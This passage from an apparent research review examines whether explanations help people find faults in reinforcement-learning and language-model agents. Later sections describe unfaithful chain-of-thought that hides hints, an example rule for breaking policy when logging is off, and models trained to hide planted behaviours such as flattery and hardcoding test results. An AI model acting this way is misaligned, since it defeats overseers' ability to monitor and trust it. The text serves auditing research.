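sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the method can do no better than guessing.

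In a simple example, two robots each have a driving score that depends only on the brightness b of the corridor. Robot A's score is 2b. Robot B's score climbs to 2 at a brightness of 0.25, then falls by 0.4 for every further 0.1. At a brightness of 0.5 both score 1, and in complete darkness both score 0. With darkness as the baseline, a complete method has to give brightness a share of 1 for both robots. But if the lights dim to 0.4, robot A's score drops to 0.8 and robot B's rises to 1.4, so the owner cannot use the shares to predict what dimming the lights will do.

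The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show that trained agents usually resemble robot B. It also doesn't cover the blur-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues, because the values in those maps don't have to add up to a particular total. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the robot, that means dimming the lights and recording the score.

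Some newer methods build this kind of experiment into the explanation. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) derives explanations from the effects of deliberate shifts. It found biases and failure modes in agents that control a pendulum or play simulated table tennis.

Researchers can also test a method on a problem whose answer they already know. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) describes a Pong game in which the agent's view went black at 15 moments, only two of which were causal. A good method should rank those two first. The agent always responds to the same picture in the same way, so researchers can replay the game with different combinations of blackouts to see which ones matter. Trying every combination would take 32,768 replays, while one of the paper's methods needed 28 to 156 in tests.

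### Confirming an explanation by editing the network

The strongest confirmation of an explanation so far comes from an experiment that changed the agent instead of the game. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin. They grouped the activity in the third of the network's five convolutional layers into a small number of patterns. Several patterns matched objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. The researchers then calculated how much each pattern raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of success.

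This helped explain individual mistakes. The agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which has no memory, jumped towards it. In another case, the agent's estimated chance of success dropped from 94 to 85 percent for a single step because the network had mistaken the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw.

Such accounts are plausible, but the researchers had chosen the examples by hand, so they derived a prediction to test. If the agent uses a particular pattern to detect buzzsaws, removing that pattern's influence should make the agent run into buzzsaws without affecting its other skills. They edited the weights to remove this influence, made a second edited agent for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent failed, by cause.

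| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Buzzsaw failures became 34 times as common, while the other kinds did not increase. The second edit also raised failures with enemies moving right, but some overlap is expected because enemies can change direction. The other columns serve as controls, since failures of every kind should have increased if the edits had merely damaged the network.

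The explanation was true but incomplete. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20 percent of levels because of them. The edit therefore caused only about 39 percent as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the edit raised this to at most around 50 percent before the agent's other skills suffered, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. An engineer using the same method to remove a shortcut could remove only half of it and believe it was gone.

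The method also depended on how the agent was trained. This one had trained on an unlimited supply of randomly generated levels. When the researchers trained agents on only 100 levels, the agents completed fewer than two thirds of new levels, and raters could make no sense of most of the patterns in the agents' networks. Hilton and colleagues suspect that varied training makes networks easier to interpret, though they call the idea highly unproven. If they are right, explanations will be hardest to obtain for narrowly trained agents, which are also the most likely to have learned shortcuts.

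Even a confirmed explanation covers only what the experiment tested. The edits showed how the agent avoids buzzsaws and enemies, but not whether it was heading for the coin or for the end of the level, as the CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues tested were.

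## Whether people find more errors when given explanations

A true explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. The direct test is to give people explanations and count the errors they find, but few researchers have done this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study. Most studies that deal with errors use a planted flaw, which researchers build into an agent so that they know the right answer. In some studies, participants only have to notice that an agent is faulty, while in others they have to diagnose or repair the fault.

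### Noticing that something is wrong

Olson and colleagues tested their counterfactual states on the Space Invaders agent that scored normally even though it could not see its own ship. They recruited 60 people who were not experts in machine learning and showed half of them these generated pictures. The other half saw nearest-neighbour counterfactuals, the most similar recorded pictures in which the agent had taken another action.

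1. Participants played the game for five minutes, then watched a video of each agent playing one full episode.
2. The researchers told them that one agent had a malfunction in its sensors and asked which one. They also asked what that agent could not see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.
3. Participants examined 20 moments of play, ten from each agent. For each moment they saw the original picture, the counterfactual and a copy with the differences highlighted, and they ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to.
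4. A chart showed each participant the totals of their own ticks for the two agents, and the researchers repeated both questions.

| Counterfactuals | When asked | Right agent | Wrong agent | Can't tell | Named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | After the videos | 17 (57%) | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Generated | After the explanations | 27 (90%) | 2 | 1 | 18 (60%) |
| Nearest neighbour | After the videos | 19 (63%) | 9 | 2 | 0 |
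| Nearest neighbour | After the explanations | 14 (47%) | 9 | 7 | 5 (17%) |

The paper reports inconsistent p-values for the generated counterfactuals, 0.0011 in one passage and 10⁻⁹ in another. The difference between the groups is still clear from the counts. After the explanations, 27 of 30 people in one group chose the right agent, compared with 14 of 30 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

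The fall from 63 to 47 percent is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to five people and is not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The number of wrong answers stayed at nine, while "can't tell" answers rose from two to seven, so the recorded pictures may have left people less sure without misleading them. Olson and colleagues conclude that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

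The generated counterfactuals exposed the flaw more clearly than the recorded pictures. In every generated counterfactual for the flawed agent, the ship stayed where it was. In the recorded pictures, the ship sometimes moved, or many aliens were added and removed at once, which hid the pattern. The recorded pictures were real game frames. A separate group of 30 people rated real frames 5.0 out of 6 for realism and the generated pictures 4.0. For this task, a small and consistent difference apparently mattered more than realism.

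Some features of the experiment probably favoured the generated pictures. The researchers doubled one generator setting for the flawed agent to make the changes easy to see, so the two agents' pictures could differ for reasons unrelated to the flaw. The tick boxes and the chart also guided participants towards the answer. An engineer with the same pictures but no list of objects might not think to ask whether the ship ever moves.

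These participants also knew that one of the agents was faulty. In some studies of image classifiers, which label single pictures and take no actions, participants had no such clear hint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition models. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's answers and an attribution map (a kind of saliency map). They then rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend the model for sale.

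With the three kinds of map tested, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on some wrongly labelled pictures. Participants also rejected a model whose top layer the researchers had reset to random numbers, and one that had to label breeds missing from its training. In all three cases, their main reason was the model's wrong labels, which they could have seen without a map.

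The fourth flawed model had learned to rely on the background. A model like this can label every picture correctly as long as the backgrounds match those in training, so the map matters more for finding the flaw. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, but individual ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended the model. Most of them said that the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, but many did not treat this as a reason to reject the model.

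All 54 people saw maps, so the study cannot show how well they would have done without the maps. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people know what dogs look like and might rely less on the labels in a task where they cannot judge the answers themselves.

Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study of 200 people included a group that received no explanations. The researchers warned some participants about possible misleading cues and did not warn the others. The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

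| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, each method lowered their rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3. The drop is statistically significant, but a 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Showing people the influential training pictures lowered the sound model's rating just as much. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores, which test for a cue the user names, gave the flawed model a median rating below 3. A lower rating also doesn't show that someone identified the cue, since vague unease could have the same effect.

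### Three measures of reliability

The explanations themselves account for part of this result. Adebayo and colleagues tested them without human readers, using the models they had trained with and without a planted cue. To confirm the difference, they took pictures that a model had not assigned to the class associated with the cue, added the cue, and counted how many moved into that class. A flawed model had to score above 85 percent on this test, and a sound one below 10 percent. They then calculated three similarities:

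- **Known-cue detection** = S(flawed model's map of a picture with the cue, ideal map that marks only the cue). A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** = S(flawed model's map of a picture without the cue, sound model's map of the same picture). A high value is bad, because the flawed model's explanation looks normal.
- **False alarm** = S(sound model's map of a picture with the cue, flawed model's map of the same picture). A high value is bad, because the sound model appears to use the cue as well.

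For maps, S is a standard index of visual similarity. The researchers treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. For the other two kinds of explanation, they used a statistical test of whether two sets of results differ. The table shows the scores for models that estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, with a hospital tag as the cue.

| Mapping method | Known-cue detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
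|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Guided backpropagation marks a known tag best but scores worst on the other two measures. It is the method that failed the random-weights check, and a method that outlines every object will outline the tag whether or not the model uses it.

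The cause-for-concern scores of the other three methods are harder to interpret. Values near 0.37 mean that the flawed and sound models' maps look quite different even without the tag. This difference is of limited use as a warning because it does not show what is wrong, and seeing it requires a sound model for comparison. An owner who had a sound model would use it instead of the flawed one.

The false-alarm scores are more worrying because they suggest that a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on that tag. Concept scores did better and showed no statistically significant sign that the sound models used the cue. This fits the results with people, where concept scores were the only explanations that led them to reject a flawed model.

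### Diagnosing the error

In the Space Invaders experiment, people found it harder to name the flaw than to pick the flawed agent. With generated counterfactuals, 27 people identified the agent, but only 18 could say that it was blind to its ship. Someone who guessed both answers would be right 12.5 percent of the time, so the nearest-neighbour group, at 17 percent, did hardly better than guessing.

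Towers and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal an agent's goal, which an engineer needs to know when an agent plays competently but pursues the wrong one. They trained four agents on Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. The first earned a point for each dot it ate, and the second earned a point for each energy pill it ate and each ghost it caught. The third earned half a point for every step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every step, so it learned to lose a life quickly.

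The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person saw four explanations from each of four methods. For every explanation, they chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Each method therefore received 400 answers, and guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| What participants saw | Right answers | Answers given confidently | Right when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 271 | 57% |
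| Rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 180 | 37% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% |

With 400 answers, guessing would usually produce between 21 and 29 percent, so the last two methods did no better than chance. The expected rewards did better overall, mainly because people recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5 percent of the time. They recognised it by the minus signs, because no other agent had negative expected rewards. For the other three goals, they averaged about 30 percent.

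Descriptions of the next action also seemed to work for one goal, survival, with a score of 46.5 percent. But participants chose survival in 144 of 400 answers, although it was correct in only 100. A preference for that answer would raise its score even if the descriptions didn't help. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants apparently read a purpose into the bright regions, as researchers had done when interpreting such maps in published papers.

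Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Across all four methods, people were confident or very confident in 859 of 1,600 answers, and 38 percent of those were right, compared with 35 percent of all answers. Confidence was somewhat informative with the videos, but people who were very confident about a next-action description were right only 21 percent of the time. Ratings of how easy or understandable an explanation was were not related to accuracy either. All 60 people in the Space Invaders study said that their explanations were useful, including the group whose accuracy fell.

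A developer who asks users whether they like an explanation will therefore learn little about whether it helps them find errors.

The 53 percent for the videos is better than guessing, but the study had no group without explanations, so this may be no better than people would do by ordinary viewing, since a clip of the agent playing is close to what anyone would look at first. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and that they did not check participants' attention after the opening questions. The agents also made some poor moves, which would make their goals harder to recognise. But participants had four goals to choose from, which is more help than an engineer would normally have.

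A fixed explanation may omit what the reader needs to see. Amitai and colleagues tested whether letting people ask for clips helps, using their query system ASQ-IT on a simulated highway. They first checked that 40 people without training in logic could use it. In four of six exercises on matching queries with clips or descriptions, about 90 percent answered correctly. Most mistakes came from ignoring conditions on the middle of a clip or confusing "behind" with "in front of".

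The fault-finding study used agents that drove normally until a trigger occurred and then switched to a different policy. One agent, for example, started trying to hit other cars once it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger. Eight used queries, while five watched up to 40 clips chosen by the policy-summary method HIGHLIGHTS. The students first chose a trigger from four options, then proposed triggers after watching two failures, and finally checked those proposals.

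Amitai and colleagues report that participants performed better with queries, and that they generated and tested their own ideas. One student, for example, planned to look for clips with the suspected trigger and then for clips that lacked part of it, as an experimenter would to isolate a cause. But Rachum and colleagues note that the HIGHLIGHTS group proposed more correct triggers at first, and that the advantage of queries appeared only during checking. Queries may therefore help people more with testing ideas than with coming up with them.

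One group had eight people and the other had five, so any comparison between them is weak evidence. Even if all eight people using queries succeeded, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if at least three of the other five failed. A researcher also sat with each participant and sometimes clarified how the system worked. The design favoured queries in one respect, because the researchers built the trigger from the same terms that the query menus offer. A flaw that depended on the speed of another car, for example, would have had no matching menu item.

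Tools that monitor a policy's training are an alternative to explanations of the policy. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that tracks actions, rewards and network weights. When it detects a symptom of a fault, it prints a warning with possible causes and remedies. For example, an agent that keeps repeating one sequence of actions may be stuck and need to explore more.

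When researchers ran RLExplorer on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, it diagnosed real faults in 83 percent of cases. In a study with 15 practitioners, it found 3.6 times more defects than manual debugging. These results look better than those for explanations of policies, but RLExplorer has a different task. It checks the training process for known faults, and a training run with none of those faults could still produce a robot that has learned to follow corridor lights or exploit its reward function.

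### Repairing the agent

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) let people edit an explanation to change how an agent behaves in *Super Mario Bros.* The agent had trained on the first level of a clone of the game, and the researchers designed a new level where it failed at three points. The agent ran into enemies when there were coins above it, hit a platform while jumping on an enemy, and jumped in circles near a trapped enemy.

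A user pauses the game and asks why the bot took one action or didn't take another. The program fills in a sentence with the action, how safe it is, the goal it serves and the features that matter most to the choice. The user can replace the features, the action and the goal with better ones. The bot then practises in a small environment that matches the edited description, with the new goal as its only reward, and the program copies what the bot learns into all similar situations. This takes 5 to 30 seconds.

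Twelve of 13 people with no expertise in reinforcement learning got the bot to finish the level. Fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. Eight said they had been able to make all the changes they wanted.

The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. A user can see Mario run into an enemy and suggest a jump without an explanation, so a version of the program that only accepted corrections might have worked as well. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi looked for the causes of the faults in a different way, by training eight new bots with altered rewards, which took three to seven hours each. Two of the bots still had all three faults, and the other six had only the first. The researchers inferred that a wrong reward function had caused two of the faults and an inaccurate model of the game had caused the other. Users in the study had repaired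 all three without needing to know the causes.

Rachum and colleagues cite another repair method, LEGIBLE, by Tappler and colleagues (2025), which raised total reward by up to 273 percent in a simulated driving task without retraining the agent. That figure is the best result from a single method, so we can't use it to tell which kind of explanation helps most.

EvalXRL, the benchmark that Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026, would make that comparison. A coding agent built on a language model receives a broken agent, its source code, the means to retrain it and one explanation method. It can use the method as often as it likes within a budget, then submits a repair. A separate program that the coding agent cannot alter measures the result:

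score = (P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

P_post is the performance of the repaired agent, P_broken is its performance before the repair, and P_clean is the performance of the same agent without the fault. The main score ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose a delivery robot without faults averages 25 points and one with a planted fault averages 5. A coding agent that uses reward decomposition raises the faulty robot's average to 19, compared with 15 for an agent that uses no explanation method.

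- With the explanation: (19 − 5) / (25 − 5) = 0.70
- Without it: (15 − 5) / (25 − 5) = 0.50
- Lift: 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20

The lift is the important figure, because a capable coding agent can repair many faults by reading the code. If another method led to a repair that left the robot with 11 points, it would score 0.30 but have a lift of −0.20, meaning the coding agent would have done better without it. If a repair left the robot with 3 points, the formula would give −0.10, which the main score would record as 0. The researchers therefore also plan to report the original value, to show when a repair made the robot worse.

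The comparison needs many repetitions. Rachum and colleagues propose at least six for each combination of fault and method, and would use a pilot to set the final number. If the standard deviation of scores between repetitions were 0.2, the lift measured from six repetitions on each side would be uncertain by about ±0.23, so a true lift of 0.20 could easily go undetected.

The choice of performance measure is just as important. The robot that lifts and drops one parcel all day earns about 411 points under its flawed reward function, while a robot that works as intended earns 25. If the benchmark used that reward, a "repaired" robot that stood still and earned nothing would score (0 − 411) / (25 − 411), or 1.06, which counts as a perfect 1. The proposal allows a separate scoring function, which for this robot should count the parcels delivered.

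EvalXRL has two controls, a coding agent with no explanation method and one that receives a plain description of the fault. The difference in how well they repair the robot shows how much a better diagnosis could help. If they repaired it equally well, an explanation method would be unlikely to help much with that fault.

The proposal reported no results, and any would apply first to coding agents. These read text and code more easily than pictures, so a saliency map might do worse with them than with a person. Rachum and colleagues suggest interviewing about 12 people to check how much human judgements agree. They also point out that a method's score depends on how well someone has packaged its instructions and examples, and that a language model may recognise a standard fault from its training data. In one study they cite, giving language models full records of a program's execution improved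 repairs in only two of six configurations. In audits of language models, tools that score well when tested alone have also often failed to help an investigator.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Researchers who plant a flaw in an agent can count how often people miss it. Delfosse and colleagues showed that a readable decision tree can also lead people to an error nobody planted, when they noticed that their Pong agents followed the opponent's paddle. But nobody knows how many other errors they overlooked in those agents, so a case like this cannot provide a detection rate.

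The detection rate for a planted flaw depends on how the researchers chose it. Olson and colleagues discarded flaws that viewers could easily notice and kept one that affected a single visible object. That is a sensible way to test whether explanations help more than watching the agent alone, but it probably exaggerates how much they help with errors in general. The chosen flaw also suits counterfactual states, which would help far less with a misspecified reward.

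Natural errors can also be messier. Rachum and colleagues plan to use faults such as a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a traffic controller trained on quiet roads but used at rush hour. They acknowledge that their list leaves out errors in data processing and mismatches between the software versions used in training and in operation, which also affect deployed systems. Several such faults may occur together, and fixing one may leave performance unchanged.

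Some studies used errors that were closer to natural ones. The Mario bot's faults arose in training, although the researchers designed a level to expose them. The programs used to test RLExplorer contained mistakes that real programmers had made. But those programmers had asked for help, so they already knew something was wrong, and the sample leaves out faults that nobody notices.

Flawed agents are also much more common in these experiments than they may be in practice. In the Space Invaders study, participants knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty. Their choices therefore could not measure the rate of false alarms, which matters more when flaws are rare. Suppose an inspector reviews 1,000 agents, of which 20 have a serious flaw, and with the help of explanations flags 90 percent of the flawed agents and 10 percent of the sound ones. The inspector would flag 18 flawed agents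 and 98 sound ones, so only 16 percent of the warnings would be correct.

Failures in these experiments may generalize to natural errors better than successes do. If people cannot pick an agent's goal from a list of four using a saliency map, they are unlikely to work it out from the same map with no list. This inference is weaker for specialists. The Ms. Pac-Man participants were members of the public who spent about 14 minutes on the whole survey, while experts who follow a structured review have more time and more information than a single explanation provides.

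## Language-model agents: their own explanations and readings of their internals

An agent built on a language model usually leaves written reasons along with a record of its actions, whereas a robot that turns into the wrong corridor leaves only a record of its movements. Before a coding agent edits a file, for example, it may write a paragraph about what is wrong with the program and how it plans to fix it. This written reasoning is the agent's chain of thought, and it is much easier to read than a saliency map or a decision tree.

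An agent's written reasoning can still be the wrong account of how it reached its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running all the text so far through its network to pick each one. That text includes the written reasoning, which can therefore influence the final answer. But it also includes the original request, and anything in the request can influence the answer directly. Suppose a coding agent opens a folder that happens to contain the expected test results. The agent may copy them into its program and write a paragraph about sorting algorithms. Nothing in the way it produces text forces it to mention the folder.

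### Whether the reasoning mentions the cue

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the answer switches to B, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The result most relevant to finding a misspecified reward is that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often to earn reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

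Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7 percent of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest share, and 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method predicted this share better than model size did. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

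These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A gap of that size between two studies is therefore weak evidence that their models differ.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. They argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, since no short text can describe everything a network computes. In their experiments with three small models, the test labelled at least 80 percent of cases unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20 percent of the time in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

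They also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of them mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 with the professor's hint. Extra samples hardly helped when the hints were hidden in metadata or visual marks.

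This measure can make a model's explanations seem to mention the hint more often than they do. If 13 of 100 responses mention the hint, faithful@16 is 0.91, but a response picked at random has an 87 percent chance of omitting it. An engineer investigating an accident has only the one record the agent left. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false, but if the omitted cue caused the error, an accurate account of everything else won't reveal the cause.

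Written reasoning is probably more reliable when the agent cannot do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, and evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links how much the reasoning affects the answer to how difficult the task is. Multiple-choice questions with a hint are close to the worst case, because the model can take the answer from the prompt.

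*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents that move around grid worlds described in text. When the researchers transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from another decision and then forced the agent to act, its action followed the transplanted text. Editing the network's internal numbers during the reasoning gave them much less control. Some failures arose even though the agent had the information it needed, so reading its beliefs, whether from its words or its internals, would not by itself explain those failures.

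### Three readings of the internals

An investigator who doubts an agent's written reasons can examine its network instead. For each token, the network holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, that every layer updates. After the last layer, the network converts the activation into a score for each token it could write next.

Gradient attribution measures how strongly each part of the input affects a decision. For a yes-or-no decision, let Δ be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and let e be the numbers that represent one input token. The token's attribution is ‖∂Δ/∂e‖, which is how fast Δ changes as e changes slightly. In a toy network with one number per input, Δ might be 3 × logging + 0.2 × tool access, so logging gets an attribution of 3 and tool access gets 0.2. Relevance patching (RelP) is a newer variant that changes how the calculation runs backwards through the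 layers.

The logit lens converts an activation from a middle layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. The scores show which words the network would favour if it stopped at that middle layer.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation a from a small number of recurring patterns:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The patterns d₁, d₂ and so on stay fixed, while their strengths f₁, f₂ and so on vary from token to token and are nearly all zero. Another language model usually labels each pattern, for example as "criticism of government", and the investigator reads the labels of the strongest patterns.

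The logit lens and the autoencoder list what the network represents at a given point, while gradient attribution estimates what would change its decision. A network deciding whether to buy a car may represent the car's colour because the request mentions it, even if the colour doesn't affect the decision.

### Models with a known rule

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested these readings on 720 models whose rules they knew.

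1. **Choose a rule.** The researchers drew a random decision tree that used between one and four of ten facts in a request.
2. **Train a model.** They trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to follow the rule, and kept it if it was right more than 95 percent of the time.
3. **Set its explanations.** A third of the models learned to state their true rule. Another third learned to state a false rule based on entirely different facts. The rest had no training in explanation.
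4. **Investigate.** A language model acting as investigator saw ten random requests with the model's decisions. It also received either nothing more, the model's own explanations, or the output of one internal tool.
5. **Score.** The investigator wrote down a rule, and another language model used it to predict the decisions on 90 further requests.

One of the paper's illustrations concerns a model that decides whether to violate a safety policy. It answers "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Suppose every other combination gives "no". A request arrives with low oversight, no logging and a risk of 90, so the answer is "yes". The truthful explanation cites those three facts. The false one cites an unauthorised user, a complexity above 80 and a trust score below 50. All three of those statements are true of this request, so checking the explanation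 against the request reveals nothing wrong. Changing the request does:

| Change | Truthful explanation predicts | False explanation predicts | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turn logging on | No | Yes | No |
| Authorise the user | Yes | No | Yes |

The investigator in *Pando* could not make such changes and had to rely on ten random requests. If every value is equally likely, a request meets all three conditions about 7 percent of the time (½ × ½ × 30/101), and 46 percent of ten-request samples contain no "yes". The benchmark's actual rules give more balanced answers, but a rule with four facts still has 16 possible paths, more than ten examples can cover.

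The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over all the rules.

| What the investigator received | No explanation training | Truthful models | Untruthful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
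| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

No internal tool beat a truthful explanation. When explanations were absent or false, gradient methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the other tools made no reliable difference. No investigator in this comparison received both an explanation and a tool's output, so the table doesn't show directly whether a tool adds anything to a truthful explanation.

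Zhong and colleagues answer that question with a proof. For the best possible investigator, the improvement from a tool obeys

accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Y is the model's decision on a new request X, D is the set of examples, V is the explanation and W is the tool's output. The term I is conditional mutual information, the amount W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If V states the whole rule, anyone can work out Y from X, so W reveals nothing further and the gain is zero. If W reveals 0.005 nats per decision (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain is at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A real investigator may gain more than the bound allows, because a tool can help it notice something that was already in the examples, or may do worse with the tool than without it.

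Prediction accuracy probably understates how useful gradient methods are for finding errors. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the investigator named the facts used in the rule, where 100 means it named all of them and no others. Among models without explanation training, RelP raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4. For rules with four facts, the score rose from 34.0 to 56.7, while prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2 to 60.8 because the investigator still couldn't recover the exact thresholds. An engineer can find a serious error without knowing any threshold, for example by learning that a model's decision to break a policy depends on whether logging is off.

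Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained about 56 percent of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2 percent of the variation in the logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, whatever the rule. An investigator who saw "colour" near the top of the logit lens list would have learned that the request was about a car, but little about whether the rule used colour.

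Zhong and colleagues then had a coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to build a better investigator. After 78 experiments, the agent had improved on RelP by only one or two points. They regard these small models with clearly labelled inputs as an easy case for internal tools. The models were also an easy case for simpler methods. A program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without using the model's internals, scored 77.1 percent on models without explanation training, close to plain gradient attribution. The program had an advantage, however, because it searched only for trees and the rule was a tree.

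### Models that hide a behaviour

Unlike the investigator in *Pando*, which knew which ten facts might matter, the investigator in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) had no such list. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russian interests, in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained four models for each behaviour (56 in all), two on documents that described it and two on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to confess, using a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

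An automated investigator chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent using only the model's inputs and outputs. In this tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text instead of replying as a chat assistant. In this format, a model may reveal information that it has learned not to output in conversation.

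Tools that work on a model's internals helped with only some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. An investigator that could steer a model's activations towards honesty succeeded only 22.3 percent of the time overall.

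A tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the investigator reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

The investigator often failed to use a helpful tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the target to continue plain text but had to write the openings itself, it never asked. This explains much of the success of the version that generated the openings automatically.

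Some tools misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on those. When it had summaries from an automated testing program, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

The third cause was that investigators failed to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed patterns with labels about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but investigators responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. People looking at saliency maps of game-playing agents had the same difficulty, since they couldn't tell from a bright region which question to ask next.

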